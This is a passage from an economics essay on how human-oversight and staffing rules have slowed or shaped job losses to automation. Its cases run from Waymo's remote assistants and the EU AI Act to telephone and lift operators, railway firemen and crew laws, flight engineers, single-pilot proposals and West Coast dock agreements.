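| Agents on duty per car in the fleet | 70 / 3,000 | 0.023, or one for 43 cars |
| Agents on duty per car on the road | 70 / 1,590 | 0.044, or one for 23 cars |
| Full-time agents per car in the fleet | 294 / 3,000 | 0.098, or one for 10 cars |

The middle figure is the supervision ratio that matters for hourly costs. If each agent costs $30 an hour, remote assistance adds about $1.30 to the hourly cost of a car on the road. Human drivers would need about 267,000 hours a week to cover those miles at the same average speed. That is work for roughly 6,700 full-time drivers, or 23 for every remote agent.

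In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies, including Aurora, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox (Senator Markey's office, 2026), about their remote staff for autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that only Waymo used staff overseas, with about half of its agents in the Philippines and the other half in Arizona and Michigan.

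Pay for the Philippine agents is harder to establish. Price guides collected by Ravindran and colleagues imply that a client pays about $6 to $16 an hour for an outsourced call-centre agent in India or the Philippines. If Waymo's agents in the Philippines cost the same, their time adds 26 to 70 cents to the cost of an hour of driving.

Florida is the only state that requires remote operators to be in the United States, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. Replacing the Philippine agents with Americans paid $30 an hour would add roughly 60 cents to $1 to the cost of each hour of driving they cover. That would create jobs in the United States, but not necessarily in the city where the taxi drivers lost theirs. It would also do little to make human drivers competitive. Waymo would need most of its remote staff even if the law didn't require them, because its cars sometimes get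 stuck.

*Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) gives a much higher figure for the former robotaxi company Cruise, with 1.5 workers assisting each car. That number probably covers operations staff in general, since Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. This works out to 0.05 to 0.07 assistants per car, which is fairly close to Waymo's ratio.

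Other workers clean the cars, update them and recover them when they break down. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who has found human faeces in the back seat. These jobs are manual, but oversight rules don't create them. A taxi driver usually cleans the car between fares, but a driverless company has to hire someone to do it.

Remote support for robotaxis still provides very few jobs. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025. At Waymo's ratio of remote agents to vehicles, they would need fewer than 800 full-time remote agents.

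### Supervising the work instead of doing it

Companies often respond to oversight rules by redesigning a job instead of keeping it. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), all at the Spanish bank Santander's AI Lab, propose a scoring procedure for such decisions. The procedure recommends keeping the human role if automation would destroy experience that nobody can write down, and letting AI do the work while a person supervises if the problem is regulation. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, above the limit of 0.70, so it becomes a supervisory role.

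Their procedure also warns managers when automated steps take up 80% or more of the time in a process, unless regulation requires a person for at least one step. A single mandatory check can therefore make it easier to justify automating everything else. The scores reflect the lab's own judgements about banking, not Santander's official policy, but a logistics company could easily reason the same way about a warehouse.

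Manual workers sometimes get the new jobs. Ravindran and colleagues describe Indian sanitation workers who retrained to operate sewer-cleaning robots. That job exists because the robot needs an operator, not because an oversight law requires one, and a worker who knows the sewers has an obvious advantage in getting it. Rideshare drivers have less of an advantage in getting remote assistance jobs. Waymo requires a driving licence, but it also tests spatial recognition and colour vision, and the job may be on another continent.

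### Does an overseer make the machine safer?

People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers carried out simulated flying tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 80% when its reliability varied. The problem appeared only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that this complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

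Human monitoring can become harder as machines improve. If a car fails dangerously once in 2,000 hours, a full-time monitor on board has to step in about once a year. If the car becomes ten times as reliable, the monitor has to step in only about once a decade but must still stay alert the whole time.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency called automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act focuses on providers and neglects other causes, such as the setting in which people use the system. A depot that gives its manager ten minutes to check 200 shifts will get little oversight, however well the provider designed the screen.

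Human oversight failed in Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, when the safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. American investigators identified this inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers and prevent complacency. Uber had replaced two-person crews with a single driver, and had stopped its software from braking hard in an emergency, leaving the driver to intervene. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

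The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even when that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker. The Uber driver only partly fits this description, because watching the road was the whole job. But the company had designed a job that research suggested people would do badly.

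Remote agents could end up in a similar position. Waymo says they advise its cars and don't steer or drive them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that giving a car even one more input can make someone its driver. If courts agreed, an agent in the Philippines could be blamed for a crash in Phoenix after answering a single question about a blocked lane.

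Remote assistance avoids some of the problems of constant monitoring. The car alerts an agent when it needs help, so the agent doesn't have to notice one failure after months of smooth driving. This works well when a car has stopped at a confusing roadwork sign, but it doesn't help when the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, because the car then sends no alert.

The average ratio is also a poor guide to emergencies in which many cars need help at once. Guillaud describes how fireworks and traffic jams on 4 July 2026 left robotaxis stranded in San Francisco with flat batteries. If 500 cars needed three minutes of help each, it would take all 70 of Waymo's agents more than 20 minutes to help them. Only the company's American response team can move a stopped car, so clearing the streets could take much longer. A city worried about such incidents would benefit more from requiring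 reserve staff than from requiring routine monitoring.

### Letting AI do the paperwork

AI can also do much of the work that oversight rules create. Ravindran and colleagues report that Indian accountants already use it to read invoices, reconcile bank statements and prepare tax returns, though the law still requires a person to sign off a company's audit. Software vendors claim large time savings, but nobody has independently checked those claims. The same tools could draft a depot's incident reports or search its logs for odd decisions.

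European legislators are encouraging tools that simplify compliance. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized companies. It also requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire, including an automated tool, for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out. If such tools cut a manager's oversight work from four hours a week to one, the annual cost at €40 an hour would fall from about €8,000 to €2,000.

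Keeping a person involved is useful because, as Rodríguez Arias and colleagues point out, AI systems tend to fail together in unfamiliar conditions, whereas people don't share the same faults and can serve as a backup. An AI monitor built on the same model as the scheduler might miss exactly the mistakes the scheduler makes. But this is a reason to keep a few capable people with time to investigate, not one person for each machine.

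Article 26 requires human overseers but doesn't specify how many, or how many hours they must work. As the tools improve, one manager could oversee the schedules of ten depots and still comply, if the oversight remained effective. To stop the cost of oversight from falling, legislators would have to require a set number of people, as Article 14 does for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

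## Telephone and lift operators: long delays without a ban

People can keep a job for decades after a machine can do it, even when the machine is legal. American telephone companies still employed operators to connect local calls almost ninety years after the invention of the automatic switch. Lift operators worked in office towers for about 25 years after engineers designed lifts that passengers could run themselves. Laws and contracts kept some train crews in work, but telephone and lift operators kept their jobs mainly for other reasons.

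### The telephone operator's other tasks

In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator. In the version that became standard, the caller turned a dial, sending electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange to complete the circuit. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, did not open its first dial exchange until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last manual exchange in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company records, newspapers and census data to explain the delay.

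For much of the first thirty years, automatic telephone equipment wasn't good enough. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 it could match operators on speed and accuracy. The company's engineers then recommended it for large cities, where they expected it to replace 70% to 80% of operators.

Connecting calls was also tied to almost everything else the company did. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who had the wrong number. Subscribers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, so AT&T had to match letters to the digits on the dial before subscribers could dial their own calls. To convert an exchange, the company had to install new equipment, hand out new telephones and directories, hire mechanics, teach customers to dial, and sometimes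 put up a new building. Preparations typically took two or three years.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a firm in this position may not automate one task at a time. Suppose each of a firm's activities depends on one shared task, as billing depended on call switching, and costs 85 cents a unit when people do everything. Automating only the shared task saves 10 cents but adds 15 cents because the machine fits badly with the manual work around it, so the cost rises to 90 cents. Automating everything saves 20 cents and avoids the mismatch, so the cost falls to 65 cents, but the firm must buy machines for every activity. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what such mismatches cost AT&T, so the model can't show how many years they delayed automation.

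Census records show that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after telephone exchanges were automated, while telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

### Why small towns waited

By the 1920s AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, but it took almost sixty more years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of this delay to the size of local markets. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has 45 times as many customers as a town with 1,000, but about 2,000 times as many possible connections. Most subscribers never call each other, so the work didn't grow quite that fast. But operators in big cities had to learn more exchange names, and a single call often passed through several operators. Automation therefore saved far more per customer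 in a city than in a small town.

To test this explanation, Feigenbaum and Gross searched 26,000 newspaper pages for conversion dates and added a list from AT&T's archives. They then compared the dates with census data for about 3,000 cities.

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

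Population predicted a city's conversion to dial service far better than any other factor measured. AT&T didn't convert sooner where a larger share of young women already had jobs, so a general shortage of workers doesn't seem to have decided the timing. Cities whose operators had formed a union by 1920 were somewhat more likely to have dial service by 1940, the opposite of what we would expect if unions had successfully resisted it. Local managers' choices also mattered. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until 1939.

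Government restrictions on the use of copper did halt nearly all new installations of automatic equipment during the Second World War. But the restrictions lasted only a few years and were meant to save copper, not operators' jobs.

### A regulated company with a reason to automate

After a settlement with the Department of Justice in 1913, AT&T was in effect a regulated monopoly. State and federal regulators set its prices to allow it a limited return on its capital. This might seem to discourage automation, because a company that cuts its costs may have to pass the savings on to customers.

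But a limit on the rate of return can also reward a company for buying machines. Suppose regulators allow a return of 7%. A telephone company that spends $1 million a year on operators can charge customers enough to cover the wages, but it earns no return on them. If it buys $5 million of switching equipment instead, it can charge customers for the cost of the equipment plus a return of $350,000 a year. Newspapers of the time often reported that a town's telephone rates rose to cover the cost of the equipment when dial service arrived.

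Regulation also hindered automation at times. AT&T needed approval to change its prices, and Congress held hearings on the loss of operators' jobs. Still, Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the rules on returns gave the company more reason to invest in machines, which counts against treating the telephone as a case of regulatory delay. They infer this from the company's incentives and from press reports, and do not measure how much regulation sped up or delayed the conversion of any exchange.

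Other countries took just as long under different rules. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so American regulation is unlikely to explain a delay that all three shared. But none of the three had much competition, so the comparison can't show whether rival companies would have automated sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt they would have, because rivals would have divided the customers and left each company with less to gain from an expensive switch.

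### What happened to the operators

The switch to automatic exchanges was slow nationally but sudden in each city. Workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment in a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the number of young women working as operators in a city then immediately fell by 50% to 80%. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women had done the job at some point.

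Historians usually lose track of women in old census records when they marry and change their names. Feigenbaum and Gross avoided this problem by using family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch, and followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared operators in cities that converted with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

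Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators, about a third below the usual rate of staying in the job. Those who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. Women over 25, more of whom had counted on the job as a career, lost the most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. The long national delay did not help operators whose own city converted early.

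Young women who reached working age after the conversion did better. Their employment rate barely changed, although operator jobs for 0.66% of all young women in these cities had disappeared. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so it is possible, but unlikely, that employment fell by as much as the loss of operators' jobs. Among those in work, the share of operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share of waitresses rose by 0.8 and that of typists and secretaries by 0.5. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, moved mostly into waitressing, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

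Feigenbaum and Gross think employers created new jobs for young women who would once have become operators. Many of the new secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in factory towns and during the Depression, when employers had less reason to create such jobs.

The total number of operators didn't fall for long. The census counted 182,000 in the telephone industry in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, but telephone companies employed about 350,000 women as operators in 1950, according to Conversable Economist. The 1950 figure may cover more kinds of job, but the telephone network was growing quickly, and customers with dial telephones still needed operators for long-distance calls and directory enquiries.

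### Lifts that passengers could run

Lift operators also outlasted several inventions that seemed to make them unnecessary.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1892 | Push buttons |
| Early 1920s | Automatic levelling at high speed |
| 1925–26 | Controls that collect several passengers on one trip |
| 1948 | Automatic doors |
| 1950 | First office building without lift operators, in Dallas |

The dates for buttons, doors and the Dallas building come from *The Evolution of Elevators*, a history by Nichols, an engineer at the lift manufacturer Otis. Early push-button lifts suited only private houses and small apartment buildings, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in Elevator World by the architectural historian Lee Gray. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the lift answered one call at a time. It also had to move slowly to stop level with the floor,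 whereas an operator could line up a fast lift by hand.

Automatic levelling allowed fast lifts to stop accurately. In 1925 three Otis engineers designed a system that stored every call and picked up all the passengers going the same way. Gray explains that passengers still had to work the doors. Power doors existed, but the operator closed them with a lever, and Gray suspects that engineers thought them unsafe without an operator. Nichols's date of 1948 presumably refers to doors that could close safely by themselves.

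Apartment owners could save on wages by buying the new system. In 1927 an employee of the Otis Elevator Company calculated that a building with two lifts running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. Office towers were harder to automate because hundreds of people arrived within a few minutes. Otis said in an advertisement for operator-run lifts that busy buildings needed full-time attendants to prevent overcrowding and get people in and out promptly. Some buildings used operators at rush hour and push buttons for the rest of the day.

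Otis later installed an electronic system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois. It favoured trips up in the morning and trips down at closing time. Otis said the system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost only 2.5% more than operator-run lifts, according to Time's *Goods & Services*. The 25-year gap between the 1925 design and the Dallas building was therefore partly technical, because self-service lifts that could serve an apartment house at night could not yet handle the morning rush in an office.

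### Fear and the 1945 strike

Miller (2026), in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, rejects the idea that a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators ended the delay in adopting automatic lifts, but admits to having told this story too. The story is popular in debates about self-driving cars, and holds that the technology was ready but passengers were too frightened to ride alone until the strike. Gizmodo reports that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes.

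The dates support Miller. The first office building without operators opened in Texas five years after the strike, and New York still had about 35,000 operators in 1950. The strike may have encouraged owners to look for an alternative, but in 1945 they could not yet buy a lift that could handle rush hour on its own.

Strikes elsewhere didn't always lead to automation either. In 1952 seven operators walked out of the Cravens Building in Oklahoma City because they earned 45 cents an hour while operators in nearby bank buildings got 75. According to OKC History's *The Ups and Downs of History*, the manager borrowed replacements from across the street. The building kept its manual lifts until 1985.

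There is better evidence that fear mattered, though mainly after 1950. *The New Yorker* reported in 1954 that many owners of new buildings still put operators in automatic lifts and would remove the operators once tenants were no longer afraid to press the buttons. Westinghouse and Otis thought nervousness among passengers was common enough to sell a remedy. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes how they introduced recorded voices that asked passengers to choose a floor or let go of the door.

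Fear of riding without an operator is a less convincing explanation for the delay in the decades before 1950, because residents of houses and small apartment buildings had been using push-button lifts on their own since the 1890s. In 1963 owners were removing operators quickly, even though some young women in New York refused to enter an empty lift and a few buildings had installed cameras so that the doorman could watch the passengers.

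### Licences, codes and contracts

Oklahoma City required operators of manual lifts to hold a city licence, which was meant to ensure that they knew what to do in a fire or an accident. In 1948 officials told eight buildings to shut down their lifts unless the operators got licences, and 69 operators collected theirs the next day. The law evidently didn't require an operator in an automatic lift, since by 1957 an oil company in the city was planning an office with self-service lifts.

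New York's building code or union contracts may have required operators in some buildings, although neither Gray nor Nichols mentions such a rule. A historian would have to check the code and contracts of the 1940s to find out. Any such rule could have delayed the first conversions, but it was too weak to save most of the jobs.

### How New York's operators disappeared

The number of lift operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, or about 9% a year. These figures are approximate and come from a union president quoted in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a republished news report. The union president expected the job to vanish within a decade. An Oklahoma newspaper reported in 1962 that automatic lifts had already replaced 40,000 operators in New York, more than the union president's total for 1950.

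The Empire State Building, which employed 100 operators, also planned to automate. It would spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 of the operators and recover the money within five years. This implies that each dismissed operator cost about $6,150 a year, compared with $1,000 in the apartment-house calculation of 1927. Consumer prices had less than doubled since then. A skyscraper may have paid its operators more than an apartment house did, but much of the difference probably reflects rising wages, which made the same machine a better investment.

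The age of a building also affected when its owner adopted self-service lifts. The owner of a new tower paid 2.5% extra for self-service and saved the operators' wages from the first day. The owners of the Empire State Building had to replace lifts that still worked, at almost $35,000 each. Owners of smaller buildings with less traffic often waited until the old equipment wore out. The Hightower Building in Oklahoma City kept manual lifts until 2005, when its manager could no longer find spare parts.

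### The only occupation on the list

The 1950 US census used 271 detailed occupations. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) found that only one of them, the lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, or because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* puts the number lost to falling demand at 32 and to obsolete technology at five.

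In Bessen's count, machines rarely took over every task in an occupation, even over sixty years that included the arrival of computers. Lift operators were unusual because driving the lift and working the doors made up nearly the whole job. Telephone operators had other tasks, so their occupation survived the introduction of dial telephones.

An occupation can stay on the list after losing most of its workers, so the count doesn't show that people rarely lose their jobs to automation. Telephone operators and typesetters, for example, aren't counted as lost, though there are now fewer of them. Partial automation can also add jobs. Nineteenth-century machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more of the cheaper cloth.

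The result also depends on how Bessen classifies the losses. Telegraph operators lost their jobs to new technology when customers switched to the telephone, but Bessen counts only the lift operators' jobs as lost to automation. The comparison ends in 2010, before any driverless taxi service had opened to the public, so it provides little evidence about whether taxi drivers could also lose their jobs to automation.

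## Railways, cockpits and docks: staffing rules and how they ended

Telephone and lift operators kept their jobs for decades with little help from the law. Contracts or statutes protected the jobs of locomotive firemen, flight engineers and dockers, so their histories are a better test of what a staffing rule can do.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire and watched the boiler. A diesel has no fire to feed, so when the first diesels appeared in the late 1920s, American railways argued that firemen were no longer needed. The firemen's union began signing agreements with individual railways in 1933. In 1937 it and nearly all the railways signed the National Diesel Agreement, which put a fireman on practically every diesel in the country. This account comes from *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (D.C. Circuit, 1967), a federal appeals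 court ruling on a later stage of the dispute.

The agreement changed practice on some railways, which had been running diesels without firemen before 1937. It is less clear why the railways signed it. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), one of the panels that presidents appoint to head off rail strikes, didn't know whether they had received anything in return. They may not have cared much at the time, since steam locomotives still pulled most trains and the rule would cost little until diesels replaced them.

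That replacement was complete by about 1959. In 1956 the railways had asked for the right to decide where to use firemen, then dropped the request and agreed to a three-year truce. In November 1959 they formally proposed to remove firemen from freight trains and from the yards where crews sort wagons.

Firemen on diesels still had work to do. They watched the left side of the track, passed signals to the engineer (the American term for the driver) and looked for faults in the locomotive. According to Emergency Board No. 154, the railways accepted that most of this work was necessary, but argued that a brakeman, who usually rode in the cab of a freight train anyway, could do it as well. They were content to keep the fireman on passenger trains, which had only two people in the cab, so the dispute was about whether a cab needed three people or two.

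### The 1963 award

A presidential commission spent 13 months on the question, held 96 days of hearings and produced 15,306 pages of transcript. In 1962 it recommended removing firemen from freight and yard service, with some exceptions, but the unions refused. A national strike would have stopped trains on 92% of the country's railway mileage. In August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, which, according to Time, it had never done in peacetime.

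The arbitrators let each railway list the freight and yard crews that it thought could work without a fireman. The union could then keep firemen on up to 10% of the listed crews. The National Mediation Board (1964), the federal agency for rail and airline labour disputes, reported that firemen who lost their posts received severance pay or other protection, depending on their length of service. A yard locomotive could run without a fireman only if it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine when the driver lets go.

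The railways cut 18,000 firemen's jobs under the award. About 20,000 firemen were still at work in 1970, some of them on passenger trains, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970). The railways told the board that the cuts had saved more than $1 billion in six years. They also said restoring the jobs would add $233 million a year to the $179 million they already spent on firemen.

Those figures work out to about $12,900 for each restored job but only $8,950 for each existing fireman, so the two sums may not cover the same expenses. The railways also had a reason to make restoration look expensive. Even at $8,950 each, the 18,000 jobs would have cost $161 million a year, roughly a quarter of the railways' net operating income in 1969.

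The award lasted two years, but the D.C. Circuit held that its expiry didn't bring the old rules back. When the union asked for many of the lost jobs back, Emergency Board No. 177 found no need for them. It recommended that the railways hire no new firemen, protect the ones they had, and let the job end by attrition, leaving each post empty when its holder retired or moved on.

An agreement of July 1972, which the United Transportation Union summarises, still provided for new firemen but required the railways to train them for promotion to engineer. In 1985 another presidential board recommended ending the roughly 5,000 remaining firemen's jobs by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

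Firemen had nearly full protection for about 27 years, from 1937 until the cuts began in 1964, and the last of them had almost fifty years. These figures overstate how long the agreement delayed job cuts, because there were few diesels in the early years. A federal court in Arkansas later found that firemen on freight diesels no longer mattered much for safety by the mid-1950s, if not earlier. If so, the agreement preserved a typical freight fireman's job for about ten years after the railways could have managed without it, and the last few thousand jobs for about thirty.

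Attrition also cut jobs quickly. The number of firemen fell from 20,000 to 5,000 in 15 years, or about 9% a year, roughly the rate at which New York lost its lift operators. At that rate, half the jobs disappear in seven and a half years.

### Arkansas and its six-man crews

Many states had their own laws on the size of train crews. Supporters called them "full-crew" laws and opponents called them "excess-crew" laws. An early study, Garrett's *The Administration of the "Full-Crew" Laws in the United States*, names a union, the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen, as the main force behind them.

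The Arkansas laws of 1907 and 1913 were the strictest. On the larger railways, freight trains of 25 or more wagons needed six men: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Many yard crews also needed six. The railways sued in 1964. They presented evidence that compliance cost $7.6 million a year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas' *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), though that figure left out some offsetting costs. No neighbouring state had a law that affected these railways, so trains picked up extra men on the way into Arkansas and dropped them on the way out. If only California required drivers in driverless trucks, the trucks would similarly have to pick up and drop off drivers at the state border.

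Seventeen short railways in Arkansas were exempt from the crew laws, which gave the court a rough comparison. They used crews of two to six men, apparently without safety problems as a result. The crew cuts under the 1963 award gave the court a second comparison. In the three years after the cuts began, accidents across the country rose and casualties fell, but both trends had started earlier. The court concluded that the smaller crews had made no substantial difference to safety, and it struck down the Arkansas laws.

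The railways' victory lasted a year, until the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago R. I. & Pac. R. Co* (1968). The Court held that legislators, not judges, should weigh the safety benefits of a larger crew against its cost. It had also ruled in 1966 that the arbitration law of 1963 didn't override state crew laws.

Legislators and voters ended the laws instead. New York repealed most of its crew law in 1966 but continued to require firemen. Washington State's voters repealed their law on freight crews the same year, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Session Laws, 1967* (1967). Arkansas voters refused to repeal theirs in 1958 and again in 1970, when 54% voted against repeal, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1970)*. In 1972, nearly 63% voted for repeal.

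According to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*, the measure that passed in 1972 protected existing employees from losing their jobs or earnings. The page's summary of the 1970 measure mentions only repeal. The added protection probably won votes. Union opposition may also have weakened, since Emergency Board No. 177 had urged the union in August 1970 to stop resisting the repeal of such laws. The older of the two Arkansas laws had lasted 65 years, remaining in force well after railroads stopped using steam locomotives.

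### The return of the crew law

States began passing crew laws again after 2015, now requiring two people on a freight train rather than six. Five states passed two-person requirements between 2016 and 2020, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2020). Washington was one of them, and in 2020 its legislature also repealed the measure voters had approved in 1966, as the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 81.40 RCW Dispositions* shows. When New York passed a two-person law, the engineers' union counted 11 states with laws on crew size, according to FreightWaves' *New York becomes next state requiring 2-person freight train crews*.

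The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, has reversed its position twice. It proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, then abandoned the plan in 2019 and tried to override the state laws. An appeals court rejected that attempt because the agency had neither followed its usual procedure nor fully explained the change (FreightWaves, *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*). In April 2024 the agency adopted a rule that requires at least two people on board unless a one-person crew would be at least as safe. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), another appeals court, upheld the rule on 11 August 2026.

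The Biden administration's rule has survived under the Trump administration, which defended it in court. BLET, the engineers' union, thanked Trump's officials for doing so. The railways had complained that the agency ignored the wages they would save with one-person crews. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges gave little weight to those lost savings, partly because the agency can approve smaller crews case by case.

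Neither side has offered strong safety evidence in public. Announcing the rule, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg appealed to common sense and noted that some freight trains are more than three miles long, METRO Magazine reports. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* counters that one-person crews already run safely. New York's governor cited the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, to justify the state's law, but that train had three people on board, so a two-person minimum would not have changed its crew.

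### Metros without drivers

Some city railways run trains with no driver. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France opened one in 1983. These lines are easier to automate than freight railways because their track is closed off and has no road crossings, and many of their stations have doors along the platform edge.

New lines have usually gone driverless more easily than old ones. Paris opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998 but did not convert Line 1, which dates from 1900, until 2011 and 2012. On London's Victoria line, trains have run automatically between stations since 1968, but an operator still sits in the cab to work the doors and start the train. London's Docklands Light Railway has never had drivers in normal service, but a member of staff travels on every train to help passengers and can take over the controls.

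A new line has no drivers to protest, but it also has stations and tunnels designed for driverless trains. London's older deep tunnels are too narrow for a walkway beside the track, which makes it harder to evacuate a train with no staff on board. Tunnel design, as well as union opposition, therefore helps explain why the Victoria line has had an operator in the cab for 58 years.

### The third seat in the cockpit

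The flight engineer sat behind the two pilots of a large airliner and looked after its engines, fuel and electrical systems. The dispute over this job ran from 1947 to 1981, according to *The third man* (Komons, 1987), the US aviation regulator's history of it. As automatic systems took over more of the monitoring, manufacturers began to design cockpits for two pilots.

United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in February 1968 but flew it with three people in the cockpit until 1981, because pilots' unions opposed a two-person crew, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by ALPA, the main American pilots' union, also says the union's policy helped to keep the third seat. It says the extra person was a safeguard if a pilot became incapacitated or the workload suddenly rose, for example when an instrument failed or the crew had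 to abandon a landing.

In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. The union threatened a walkout for 2 March 1981, then called it off in return for an independent review. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) began work on 5 March and reported on 2 July. It considered the planned Boeing 757 and 767 as well as the DC-9-80, and concluded that a third crew member was not necessary for safety. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called the conclusion a blow to the union.

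The task force ended the dispute in four months, whereas the railway commission of 1960–62 took 13 months and settled nothing. One likely reason is that the airlines' decision concerned aircraft they were only starting to buy. A ruling against the firemen threatened the jobs of thousands of men on locomotives already in service. Flight engineers, however, could keep working in older jets after the ruling against the third seat, until the airlines retired those planes. American airlines were still carrying passengers in Boeing 727s with three-seat cockpits in the early 2000s.

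The long-run job loss was still large. If an airline needs five crews for each jet, replacing a jet that has a three-person cockpit crew with a two-pilot jet removes five cockpit jobs, or one in three.

### From two pilots to one

Manufacturers have since proposed taking another pilot off duty during cruise. Under the plan, which Airbus and Dassault supported, one pilot would fly a large airliner while the other rested. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, considered allowing this as early as 2027, though it had dismissed having a single pilot for the whole flight by 2030 as unrealistic, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*.

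EASA had commissioned research on both ideas, mainly from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. According to African Pilot, the final report, published in June 2025, found that the researchers could not currently show that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the cockpit would need, including systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic backup.

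The second pilot is therefore a poor example of a job that survives only because of a rule. Part of the job is to take over if the first pilot collapses, and airliners in service can't yet do that to the required standard. Regulators decided in 1981 that a flight would be as safe with one person fewer, but in 2025 they decided it wouldn't. This suggests that the safety test isn't merely a cover for protecting jobs. It does favour existing practice, as the test for beacons on driverless trucks did.

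### Machines for guaranteed pay on the West Coast docks

Until 1960, contracts and custom on the US West Coast limited the weight of each crane load, fixed the number of men in a gang and made dockers handle some cargo twice. On 18 October 1960, the longshore union, the ILWU, agreed with the shipping employers to give up most of these rules. The agreement, reproduced in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960), let the employers change their methods, use labour-saving devices and run the work efficiently, as long as they observed the safety provisions.

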